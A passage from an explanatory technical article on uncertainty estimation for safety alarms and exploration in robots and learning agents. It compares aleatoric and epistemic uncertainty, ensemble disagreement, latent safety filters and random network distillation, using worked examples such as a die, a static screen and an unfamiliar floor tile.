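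However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra inputs tend to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn and needs more data to learn it. On the first day with the barometer, the model has not yet learned either of the two rates. The estimate of chance is itself partly guesswork, as *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Analysis* explains for wind loads on buildings. Engineers treat the wind as random, but they estimate its long-term statistics from a limited historical record, and more data would improve those estimates.

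### Chance relative to computing power

Prediction depends on computing power as well as inputs. A screen of static may get its pixels from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. At 20 frames per second, the screen of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels shows 7.2 million pixel values in an hour, all of which the program can compute from a 128-bit seed. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can predict every frame. Someone who knows only the program could work out the seed from two frames if they had unlimited computing power, because two frames contain 200 bits, which is almost certainly enough to rule out every other seed, but no real observer could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds.

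In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build a theory of information around observers with limited computing time. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a given time, and choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected surprise. The length of that program, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that the observer can extract. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer.

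The n-bit output of a secure pseudorandom generator provably has a time-bounded entropy of almost n bits for every observer limited to polynomial time (roughly, to calculations whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Its epiplexity is close to a constant, so there is practically nothing for such an observer to learn. Its ordinary Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which is a conjecture, though modern cryptography relies on it.

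Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on cellular automata, rows of black-or-white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The models saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned a rule that produced simple periodic patterns, and they improved slowly throughout training on rule 54. They made no progress on rule 30, even though nothing in the rule is random. In a separate test, a model did learn to predict rule 30 when it ran for only eight steps, so whether the same rule looks lawful or random can depend on the number of steps.

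*The Beautiful Deception* (2025) gives a more general definition, in which a sequence is random relative to a class of algorithms if none of them can reliably distinguish it from a truly random one. It also speculates that there may be no other kind of randomness. A detector's designer doesn't have to settle that question. If no world model that could run on the robot will ever predict the static, the detector should treat it as chance, whatever produces it. Something like rule 54 is harder to classify, because whether it can be predicted depends on the world model's size and training time. Finzi and colleagues expect more computing power to usually turn some of the apparent randomness into structure, so a designer who installs a larger world model may have to revise what counts as noise.

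### Too many meanings for two words

Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that uncertainty depends on the model, but they also think researchers use two terms for more than two quantities and then treat those quantities as equal. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty the model would still have after unlimited data, or the first term on the right of the entropy formula. "Epistemic uncertainty" can mean uncertainty about the parameters, the mutual information, or the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty of the prediction. Uncertainty about the parameters can be large even when the prediction is certain, since many settings of a network's weights may give the same output.

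The coin of unknown bias shows why the other quantities differ too. The formula gives it an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.72 bits. With more and more tosses, the model's uncertainty about the next one approaches 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 bits if it has two heads. The 0.72 bits are the model's current estimate of that final figure, and the estimate changes with every toss even though the coin stays the same.

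Bickford Smith and colleagues ran simulations simple enough for exact calculation and found that the mutual information could be a poor estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty of the prediction. It was closer to how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters, which may explain why it works well for choosing which data to collect. In their experiments it worked better than total entropy for that task, even though total entropy tended to be the better estimate of the reduction from unlimited data.

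Their replacement defines uncertainty in terms of a decision. Someone has to choose an action without knowing some fact z, and a loss function measures how bad each action is for each value of z. The uncertainty is the lowest expected loss any action can achieve under the model's probabilities. This is the variance if the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy if the action is to state probabilities and the loss is Shannon surprise. The choice between variance and entropy, which differed so much for the die stuck on three, then depends on what the prediction is for.

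For an alarm, the decision is whether to halt the agent, and z is whether the current state is unfamiliar. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that the state is unfamiliar. The expected loss is 20p if the agent carries on and 1 − p if it halts, so it should halt once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The uncertainty is the smaller of these two expected losses. It peaks at that threshold, whereas entropy would peak at p = 1/2.

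This calculation doesn't include the next number on the die. Uncertainty about the roll matters only if the roll helps reveal whether the state is unfamiliar, so in principle the noisy TV is no longer a problem. The remaining difficulty is estimating p, because a model trained only on familiar states gives no reliable value for it. The other scores in the field are attempts to find a substitute.

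Bickford Smith and colleagues split uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts by comparing the current uncertainty with the uncertainty expected after unlimited new data. The split depends on the loss, how the model learns, and the method of collecting the new data. The collection method stops mattering only in special cases, such as when the model's assumptions are correct, it updates its probabilities exactly, and the data cover every possible input densely. Data from a robot that stays on its usual floor don't meet the last condition.

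### Ignorance that more data doesn't remove

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that a common measure of epistemic uncertainty is incompatible with a common definition of it. The measure equates epistemic uncertainty with the mutual information. The definition, which Young quotes from Kendall and Gal, is "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data".

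The construction has two regions and a hidden bit, J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from the first region, where every outcome is a fair coin flip independent of J. In the second region, the outcome always equals J. The model has to predict an outcome in the second region.

The uncertainty in the second region is 1 bit, since J is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Anyone who knew J would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is the full bit. According to the measure, then, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. But the training data look the same whichever value J has, and a million more coin flips from the first region would leave the uncertainty at exactly 1 bit, so according to the definition it isn't epistemic. If uncertainty can only be epistemic or aleatoric, it must be aleatoric, yet the aleatoric part is zero. A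 single observation from the second region, however, would reveal J and remove the uncertainty.

The result also holds when the second region is noisy. If the outcome there matches J only 90% of the time, the epistemic part starts at 0.53 bits. More data from the first region still don't change it, while ten observations from the second bring it below 0.01 bits.

A more serious objection is that real training data are rarely separated this cleanly. Young therefore lets a small share of them come from the second region. The epistemic uncertainty then eventually vanishes, as the definition requires, but this can take a very long time. If one observation in a million comes from the second region, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 780,000 observations. The strict contradiction requires zero overlap, but a small overlap makes little practical difference to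 a robot with a finite training set.

Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one is able to collect, and distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, within the given model | The next roll of the familiar die |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The bias of a die that the agent has seen only ten times |
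| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | How the new tile behaves |

The new tile is a case of Young's second region, and its grip corresponds to J. Every ordinary run takes place on the old tiles, so its outcome doesn't depend on the new tile's grip. The robot could repeat those runs for years without learning whether the new tile is slippery, but one step onto it, or one test by an engineer, could reveal this. A state outside the training distribution has mechanism-reducible uncertainty because more data from the same distribution never include it.

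This holds only to the extent that familiar states carry no information about the unfamiliar one. If grip depends on roughness in the same way for all tiles, and the robot can see how rough the new tile is, then more experience of old tiles improves the prediction. Heiss and colleagues make a similar point about models in general, that confident predictions far from the data may be justified if the true relationship is known to be a straight line. How much of the uncertainty about a new state is mechanism-reducible thus depends on assumptions about how new states relate to familiar ones, which can't be fully checked against the training data.

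More data can increase epistemic uncertainty. Young gives the example of two independent random bits, J and the outcome y, and a sensor that reports only whether they are equal. Before the reading, knowing J would not help predict y, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about y is all aleatoric. After the reading, knowing J would reveal y, so the same bit is all epistemic, even though the reading alone doesn't improve the prediction of y. In a simulation of a different problem, where data from the familiar region couldn't settle the question, the mutual information rose by about a quarter as the sample grew from 2 to 32 observations.

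### "Reducible in principle"

Defenders of the usual definition can reply that this reading is too literal. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that some data could reduce in principle, and an observation from the second region would count as such data. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) in effect adopt this position in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an experiment can reduce, and accept that the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty then depends on the equipment available.

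Young replies that this abandons the definition as written. If reducibility depends on which data one may collect, ignorance that more of the same data would remove differs from ignorance that only another source would remove, which is the three-way split. If every conceivable observation is allowed, the definition just repeats the measure.

Young also argues that researchers still follow the literal reading in practice, whatever they say when asked. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the usual kind. Some papers validate a score by showing that it falls as the training set grows, and in at least one evidential method the formula itself makes the score fall this way. Young's further theorems extend the criticism to ensemble disagreement.

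The reply reasonably describes what people mean, and Young doesn't claim to be the first to notice the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already asked what "reducible" means, and Bickford Smith and colleagues had given an answer that depends on how the data are gathered. The proof adds a case in which the difference is as large as possible. This is the important case for safety alarms, because the unfamiliar states they are meant to detect are missing from the training data by design.

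### Using the distinction in a detector

The distinction remains useful once the designer has fixed the model, its inputs and its computing power. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend it on practical grounds, because it shows which uncertainties within a given model someone could reduce. They add that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mislabels it may miss this dependence.

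If a model treats a die as certainly fair, one roll doesn't change its prediction for the next. If it gives equal probability to the die being fair or stuck on six, its predicted probability of a six is 58% on the first roll and 88% after one six. Errors due to uncertainty about which kind of die is being rolled have a common cause, so they tend to be in the same direction, while the errors from a known fair die are independent. A detector can use this pattern by examining several steps together. The test is imperfect because some noise also persists from step to step. For example, a gust of wind may push a robot the same way for several seconds.

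The three-way split also affects what operators should do after an alarm. If the uncertainty is sample-reducible, the agent may only need more ordinary runs. If it is mechanism-reducible, more ordinary runs won't help, and someone has to test the unfamiliar state deliberately. Young points out that a single epistemic score doesn't distinguish between these two recommendations. A statistical test can show that ordinary data do reduce the uncertainty, and in simulations it gave the right answer in all twenty trials. But it needs a complete list of the possible hypotheses and their probabilities, which the designer of a neural network rarely has, and a score that looks flat is inconclusive because it may be falling slowly.

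The usual checks also can't show whether a detector recognizes mechanism-reducible uncertainty. In the two-region construction, a model that gives each outcome in the second region a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, because that is the correct probability for anyone who doesn't know J. It gives the same 50% for the coin flips in the first region, where there is nothing to learn. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's own uncertainty isn't a reliable guide to whether the model should be trusted, and call for tests against an outside source of truth. Such a test for the detector on Alice's robot would place unfamiliar tiles, a die and a screen of static on the test floor and record which of them set off the alarm.

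## Ensemble disagreement

Splitting a network's uncertainty exactly requires the probability of every possible setting of its weights, which nobody can calculate for a large network. Ensemble disagreement is a substitute that takes far less computation. A designer trains several models separately on the same problem and measures how far apart their predictions are. The models should agree where the data determine what will happen, but can differ where the data leave it open.

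Ensemble disagreement comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label. One such method trains several classifiers and requests labels for the examples on which they disagree most. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) turned this disagreement into a reward for curious agents.

### Computing the score

They train five models to predict features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. Each model starts from different random weights and learns from its own sample of the agent's experience. The samples come from the bootstrap, which draws transitions at random with replacement, so some transitions appear several times in a sample and others not at all. For a single predicted number, the score is

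average over the models of (f − a)²,

where f is one model's prediction and a is the average prediction of all five. For a list of features, the detector adds up the squares.

This formula doesn't use the actual next observation, so the score is input-based, and a detector can compute it for any action before the agent takes it.

Training on squared error moves every model's prediction towards the average outcome. After enough rolls of the familiar die, all five predict about 3.5. They are wrong on every roll, but they all make the same error, so the score approaches zero. Of the three parts of squared error described earlier (noise, squared bias and variance), this score estimates only the variance.

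Disagreement also leaves out any other error that the models share. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys don't move at random, but each one's position is extremely hard to predict, so a curious agent could play with them forever. If all five models converge on the same poor prediction, their disagreement falls even though the prediction error doesn't.

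### The cost of noise

Noise still determines how long the models take to agree. Suppose each model has seen n outcomes of its own in a state where the noise has variance v. Its estimate of the average then has variance v/n. In a large ensemble the expected disagreement is practically the same. With only five models it is a fifth lower, because the score measures each model's distance from the average of the same five. For a large ensemble and a threshold of 0.01, the alarm goes quiet after these numbers of visits:

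| State | Noise variance | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet state, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rain on 20% of days, scored as 0 or 1 | 0.16 | 16 |
| Noisy state, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Familiar die | 2.92 | 292 |

Bootstrapped models resample the same n outcomes, which lowers their average disagreement to v(n − 1)/n². The difference matters only in the first few visits. After a single visit, every resample is identical, so the models may agree before they have learned much.

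A frozen detector does not learn from states it encounters after training. If a state with variance 1 appears only 50 times in the training data, its score will remain near 0.02, and the detector will raise an alarm every time it encounters that state. Doubling the threshold would prevent this, but the detector would then miss any unfamiliar state where the models' disagreement is below the new threshold.

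The variance among a small ensemble's predictions is also a noisy estimate of their true spread. If five models' predictions of a number follow a normal distribution, their variance will be less than a tenth of its average value about 1.8% of the time. Averaging over many features helps if the models' errors on them are independent. If the errors are correlated, an ensemble can still give an unfamiliar tile a low score by chance, and a frozen ensemble will repeat that score every time.

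### Models that predict whole distributions

The variance of the models' mean predictions misses some disagreement, because two probabilistic models may predict the same average outcome but otherwise different distributions. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) uses a measure that compares whole distributions.

They start from the information an agent would gain by acting. Suppose each of several models t has the same probability p(t) of being correct, and gives the probability p(s | t) to the next state s. Observing s would change the probabilities of the models, and the information gain is the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new. Before acting, nobody knows s, so the detector averages the gain over the outcomes that the ensemble predicts:

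sum over s of p(s) × KL(new probabilities given s ‖ old probabilities).

By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a model is p(t) × p(s | t) / p(s). Substituting this and rearranging gives

H[average of the predictions] − average of H[each prediction],

where H is the entropy. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It equals the mutual information from the earlier entropy formula when θ is the choice of model. If half the models predict a fair die and half predict a six every time, the result is the 0.655 bits calculated above. If all of them predict a fair die, it is zero.

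For continuous outcomes, each model typically predicts a normal distribution, and the entropy of a mixture of normal distributions has no exact formula. Shyam and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, −log ∫p², which has an exact formula for these mixtures. They describe the resulting measure, the Jensen–Rényi divergence, as "functionally equivalent" to the original.

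In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) begin from the same starting point but simplify the calculation. All their models predict normal distributions with the same fixed width, so the average entropy of the predictions is constant. Only the entropy of the mixture can change, and it grows as the means move apart. They measure that distance by the variance of the means, which is the simple score again. They note that this score also works where the noise varies between states, but that it then measures only information about the mean.

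Two models are enough to show how the measures differ:

| Predictions of the two models | Variance of the means | Jensen–Rényi divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Means 0.5 apart, both with standard deviation 1 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| Means 0.5 apart, both with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.691 |
| Same mean, standard deviations 0.1 and 1 | 0 | −0.088 |

A gap of 0.5 between the means is small compared with the noise in the first row and large in the second, but the variance of the means is the same in both. In the third row, the models disagree only about how noisy the outcome is. The variance of the means doesn't reflect this disagreement, and the Jensen–Rényi divergence is worse because it is negative, which is lower than its value of zero for perfect agreement. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.43 nats, so the two divergences aren't equivalent when models disagree mainly about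 the noise.

Measuring disagreement relative to the noise also reduces the number of extra visits that noisy states need. If the variance of the models' means is v/n after n visits, and each model correctly predicts noise of variance v, the mutual information is about 1/(2n) nats regardless of v. The quiet state and the noisy state then need the same number of visits. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a general version for classification, in which the mutual information falls in proportion to 1/n if the model can represent the truth and the data eventually determine its parameters. For a die, their formula gives 5/(2n) nats, whether the die is fair or loaded.

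Every model must now learn the noise as well as the mean, which brings in the problems of variance heads described earlier. Shyam and colleagues worried that in a nearly deterministic environment, an agent would waste effort making the models' tiny predicted variances match. They added a setting that controls how much those variances count, and fixed it at 0.1 in all their continuous experiments. Each variance in the formula was therefore a weighted average, with nine tenths of the weight on a common upper limit and only one tenth on the model's own prediction. In practice, this made their method much closer to the fixed-width version than the derivation suggests.

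### The five test cases

With the simple variance score, a large ensemble and a threshold of 0.01, the familiar die triggers the alarm for roughly its first 292 rolls and then stops triggering it, whatever number comes up.

On the static screen no frame repeats, so the models have to learn that the current frame carries no information about the next. Suppose each model predicts a pixel as a weighted sum of the 100 current pixels plus a constant. It then has 101 weights to learn, and the disagreement per pixel after n frames is roughly 0.25 × 101/n. That reaches 0.01 after about 2,500 frames, or two minutes at 20 frames per second. From then on, even new frames get low scores, because the models all predict gray for the next frame. A large network has many more weights and may need much longer.

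The weather is similar but takes longer to learn. If the agent distinguishes 50 equally common kinds of morning, each with a 20% chance of rain, it needs to see about 16 of each, which takes about 800 days. A rare kind of morning can set off the alarm for years, which is arguably correct, since the agent has little experience of it.

The new tile is the best case for ensemble disagreement. If the models extrapolate differently to the tile's color or texture, the alarm goes off while the robot is still on the old floor, and a planner can choose another route. But the method does not guarantee that they will extrapolate differently.

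A frozen ensemble's score depends only on its input, so the swapped die, which looks the same, gets the same score. Continued learning hardly helps. The expected disagreement of bootstrapped models is about 0.0097 after 300 fair rolls, and still 0.0097 after another 20 rolls that are all sixes. The sixes raise the score by making the recorded outcomes more varied, but the extra data lower it by the same amount. An ensemble that received the recent rolls as part of its input might react to the run, because a history of ten sixes is unfamiliar.

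### Early experiments

The first tests used curious agents. Pathak and colleagues ran an early version of the handwritten-digit test described above. With enough data, the disagreement reward fell almost to zero for both the predictable and the random pairs, while the prediction error stayed higher for the random ones. In the maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error without the TV and remote control, and better with them. It also did better in Atari games that, half of the time, repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it chose.

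They also tested a real robot arm that learned to handle objects without external reward. After 700 interactions, the arm touched or moved unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts when driven by disagreement, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% when driven by prediction error. The two agents also learned in different ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the score. Because disagreement doesn't depend on the unknown outcome, the team could improve the policy directly by following the gradient of the score, whereas the prediction-error agent had to learn by trial and error.

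Shyam and colleagues tested their measure on a chain of 50 states in which the effects of "left" and "right" were swapped at random in about half the states. Their agent tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two other methods had covered 40% after 60 episodes. When they turned the leftmost state into a random trap, the agent slowed down but still explored the chain. In a simulated maze with slightly noisy movement, their agent also beat a version that used the variance of sampled trajectories. That version couldn't separate chance from disagreement between the models, because both make the samples vary.

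### Safety filters and driving agents

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use an ensemble to protect a robot rather than to encourage exploration. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to failure with a safer one. Their filter uses a world model that predicts compressed codes of camera images, and such a model can make confident but wrong predictions about situations outside its training data.

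Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the world model predicts what would happen if the car entered that region, the predicted car jumps to a safe place outside it. A detector that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar would not flag this prediction. Seo and colleagues therefore score the transition, meaning the current code together with the action.

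Each model in their ensemble predicts a mean and a variance for the next code, and the score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence between these predictions. They reject the plain variance of predictions because it mixes noise with lack of knowledge, which can make the filter too cautious or too lax. The table above suggests that the divergence also has a weakness, since it can drop when the models disagree about the noise.

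The designer sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses separate data to guarantee an error rate. If new runs resemble the old ones, familiar transitions will exceed the threshold no more often than the designer allows. This limits false alarms but not misses, because the separate data contain no unfamiliar transitions. The filter then treats every transition above the threshold as a failure and learns a fallback policy that steers the robot away before it reaches one. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter prevented failures even though the world model's training data covered few of the possible hazards. In one test, a person steered the arm through a game of *Jenga*.

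An ensemble that works on compressed codes can't disagree about anything the codes leave out. If a new tile gets the same code as an old one, every model receives a familiar input. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that filters fail when the code lacks safety-relevant information. It compares three designs on a visual navigation task. The best design used a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, alongside the world model. It blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. But people can label only hazards they have seen, so the separate encoder may not help with a new tile.

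A driving agent in *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement for its original purpose, exploration without outside rewards. Several small networks predict the next code of a shared world model, and the average variance of their predictions is the reward. Training these networks can't alter the world model, so the codes don't change to suit the ensemble. Small networks also reduce the main practical drawback of ensembles, the need to train and run several models. Sekar and colleagues used five and found that they added little computation.

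### When models agree without knowing

Young proves that disagreement can be far from the mutual information it is meant to estimate. In one theorem, networks learn from many artificial worlds, each a fresh copy of the two-region construction with 90% matching, and must predict an outcome in the second region from data in the first. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is 50%, so every well-trained model predicts 50% and the disagreement vanishes.

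The true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats (the 0.53 bits given earlier) throughout. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty faithfully, about half the models would have predicted 10% and half 90%.

This collapse can happen only if training penalizes errors in the second region, as it does when a robot's world model learns in thousands of simulated worlds, each with its own hidden friction. It can't happen in an ensemble trained only on one real floor, because nothing in that training corrects the ensemble's predictions about the new tile.

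Young's other theorem covers that situation, at least for linear models with more weights than data points. Training changes the weights only in directions the data cover, so in all other directions they keep their random starting values. If the starting weights have variance α², the disagreement about a new input is α² times the squared length of the part of the input that lies in those other directions.

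Suppose two numbers describe a floor tile and the second is zero for every tile in the training data, so training never changes its weight. On a new tile where that number is 1, the models differ only in their starting weights, and the disagreement is α². Starting with α = 1 gives a score of 1, and starting with α = 0.05 gives 0.0025. With a threshold of 0.01, the first detector flags the tile and the second misses it, although both have learned the same things from the same data.

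The correct Bayesian answer has the same form but uses the variance the designer believes the weights have in place of α². In Young's simulations, with 60 weights and 20 data points, disagreement closely matched the theorem and equaled the Bayesian answer only when the two variances were equal.

In the linear case, the ensemble's disagreement is wrong only by a common factor, so an alarm can still use it to rank new inputs in the right order. The alarm's threshold depends on that factor, however, and normal runs provide little help in choosing the threshold, because their spread comes from noise and limited data, not from the weights that training left unchanged.

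### Random priors

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to control what models predict where there are no data. Each model in the ensemble is the sum of two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns so that the sum fits the data. Where data are plentiful, the trained network compensates for the fixed one and the models agree. Elsewhere the fixed networks still differ, so the models usually disagree.

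Models trained on bootstrap resamples may agree even about unfamiliar states. If every reward so far has been zero, every resample contains only zeros, and all the models may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. Similarly, if every tile so far had the same grip, the models might all predict that grip for a new tile.

Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, each model in the ensemble is an exact random draw from the Bayesian posterior. This holds if the fixed part comes from the designer's true prior, the training outcomes get added noise of the right size, and a penalty of the right strength keeps the learned weights small. For deep networks, they have only experiments. They tested an exploration problem in which the number of episodes needed by random actions doubles with each added step. Ensembles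 with fixed random networks solved much larger versions of it than ensembles without them. On a task in which an agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, only the ensembles with fixed random networks earned any positive reward among the methods they tried. These ensembles predicted future rewards rather than next observations, so the results support the mechanism but don't test it as an alarm.

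They also criticize dropout, which takes less compute than an ensemble and gets many predictions from one network by switching off random units. They prove that the spread of these predictions stays the same when the whole dataset is duplicated, so a thousand identical observations give the same spread as one. That may explain why dropout did worse than a real ensemble in the Atari tests by Pathak and colleagues.

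Random priors let a designer set the scale deliberately instead of leaving it to accident, but choosing the right scale still requires deciding how different an unseen tile could be. Random priors also don't prevent the collapse, because the trained network can learn to cancel the fixed network's output wherever training penalizes the prediction.

### How well ensembles separate the two

Young places practical ensembles between the extremes described by the two theorems, because designers stop training early and tune the starting weights. This is plausible for ordinary deep ensembles, whose models train on the same data and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. But the experiments supporting the theorems use small artificial problems and don't show where between the extremes a particular robot's ensemble would lie.

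Jain and Bates prove that an ensemble trained on bootstrap samples gives the correct mutual information as data accumulate, assuming the data eventually determine the model. They then split the ensemble's disagreement into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to random choices in training. Deep ensembles capture only the second part, but it was usually the larger one in Jain and Bates's classification experiments.

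This doesn't contradict Young, whose construction violates the assumption because no amount of data from the first region determines the hidden bit. The experimental finding also fits both views. Disagreement that comes mostly from random choices in training may track real uncertainty, as Jain and Bates argue, or it may be the leftover starting noise in Young's theorem. The new tile is closer to Young's case because ordinary runs provide no data about it.

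Benchmarks on images favor ensembles. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes them as the de facto gold standard, although their lead narrows once the individual models are well calibrated. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests 19 combinations of methods on three datasets. It checks whether the measure that theory recommends for a task outperforms the measure meant for the other kind of uncertainty. Deep ensembles did best both on this test and in overall performance. According to the study, other methods may fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty because their epistemic estimates collapse.

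Even if an ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty, it may get their relative sizes wrong. *CLEAR* (2025) points out that a method can underestimate the noise while overestimating the lack of knowledge, so it uses data to adjust the ratio between them instead of just adding them. A detector that uses only the disagreement doesn't depend on that ratio, but it does depend on the disagreement being small in noisy places. Hou and colleagues found that methods based on uncertainty eventually escape a noisy TV, but only after a lot of experience. In one of their tests, adding noise reduced the share of states that an ensemble agent explored from 91% to 61%.

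## Random network distillation

An ensemble's predictions take longest to converge where outcomes are noisy, because each model has to average out the noise in its own data. Random network distillation (RND) avoids this by replacing outcome prediction with a made-up task whose answer is determined by the current observation alone.

### The algorithm

RND uses two neural networks that take the same observation x and return a list of numbers. Both start with random weights. The target network, f, keeps its weights forever, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for the same observation. The predictor network, g, learns to copy that output. A detector based on RND works like this:

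1. Collect observations from ordinary runs and normalize them.
2. Compute the target's output f(x) for each one.
3. Adjust the predictor's weights by gradient descent to reduce the squared distance ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².
4. For each new observation, compute the same distance and use it as the score.

The predictor matches the target's output well on observations like those it was trained on, but nothing trains it to match the target on others. A curious agent keeps training the predictor as it explores, while a frozen detector doesn't.

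Normalization matters more here than in most networks. Burda and colleagues point out that a frozen target can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, so without normalization its output may hardly vary and carry little information about them. The predictor could then match the target almost everywhere by outputting a constant, so the score would be low even for new observations. They therefore subtract each input's running mean, divide by its running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. Both networks get the same normalized input.

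Clipping loses some information. If a temperature sensor normally reads 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.1, readings of 21 and 80 degrees both become 5 after normalization and clipping, and get the same score. A frozen detector should also freeze the mean and standard deviation, since a running average would slowly adjust to a new situation.

### The argument for immunity to noise

Burda and colleagues argue that RND removes two of the four sources of prediction error listed earlier, randomness and a model that is too limited. The target is a deterministic function, and the designer can choose one that the predictor is able to represent. In the earlier example of the repeating film, the predictor only has to match the target's output on the current frame, not predict the next frame, so it has all the information it needs. Once it has learned the film's frames, the score stays low.

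If the predictor and target have the same architecture, the predictor can represent the target exactly, since copying the target's weights would give a perfect match. But training may not find a good match even on familiar observations, so failed optimization can still cause false alarms. Finding a perfect copy would be worse for safety, because the score would then be zero everywhere, including in states the agent had never seen. RND works only if the predictor learns the target where it has data and fails to learn it elsewhere.

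Burda and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with an experiment on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the share of the other digit while keeping the total number of images fixed. The error on new images of that digit was high when the training data contained few examples of it and fell as the number grew. At least for these images, ordinary gradient descent therefore didn't generalize so well that the error stopped reflecting novelty.

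The target network is deterministic, so the correct output for a given observation is always the same. The observations themselves can still be random, however, and there may be no limit to how many different ones appear.

### The five test cases

The familiar die has six faces, so a camera at a fixed angle in constant light records only six different images of it. The predictor soon learns the target's output for all six, so the score stays low whatever the next roll is.

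The static screen is much harder because no frame repeats. The predictor has to learn the target's behavior on static in general. How long this takes depends on how complicated the target is. Suppose its output is a sum of terms, each depending on a small group of the screen's 100 black-or-white pixels. Since the answers contain no noise, a predictor of the same form needs roughly as many frames as there are weights to learn:

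| Largest group of pixels in one term | Weights to learn | Time at 20 frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 5,051 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 166,751 | 2.3 hours |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 2.4 days |

With one weight per pixel, RND does far better than the earlier ensemble, which needed about 2,500 frames to average out the randomness of the next frame. A real target network also combines pixels in larger groups, and the part of its output that depends on these groups can keep the score high for a very long time. RND removes the problem of random transitions, but not the problem of endlessly varied observations. Hou and colleagues list it among methods that need massive amounts of data before they reliably filter out noise.

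The weather causes less trouble because an ordinary wet day looks like many earlier ones. RND gives it a low score whatever the forecast was, though a first hailstorm would score high. The ensemble needed about 16 mornings of each kind to average out the rain, while RND only needs enough similar mornings to learn to match the target network's output on them.

RND can flag the new tile as soon as the camera sees it, before the robot steps on it. This works only if the tile looks different. A familiar tile that has become slippery produces familiar images, so its score stays low.

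RND misses the swapped die for the same reason. The predictor was trained on images of all six faces, so the hundredth six in a row gets the same low score as the first. If the predictor keeps learning, the repeated sixes only make it match the target more closely on that image. Using the last ten rolls as a single input doesn't clearly help. A fair die has about 60 million equally likely sequences of ten, so almost every ordinary sequence is also new, as with a screen of static. Ten sixes might still stand out, because they lie at the edge of the possible inputs, where the predictor may extrapolate badly.

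### Montezuma's Revenge

RND became known through *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to collect keys and cross many rooms between rewards. In 2018 this was a standard example of a game that learning agents couldn't explore. Burda and colleagues' RND agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the exploration reward, 3,700 for the best earlier method, and 4,753 for an average human player. The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even without the game's own rewards, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms.

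"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also tests an agent with the same design, except that its predictor had to predict the target's output for the next observation from the current observation and action. The agent averaged 400 points and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through. This unpredictability kept earning it a reward, as in the noisy-TV problem. RND soon stops rewarding visits to either room because both become familiar.

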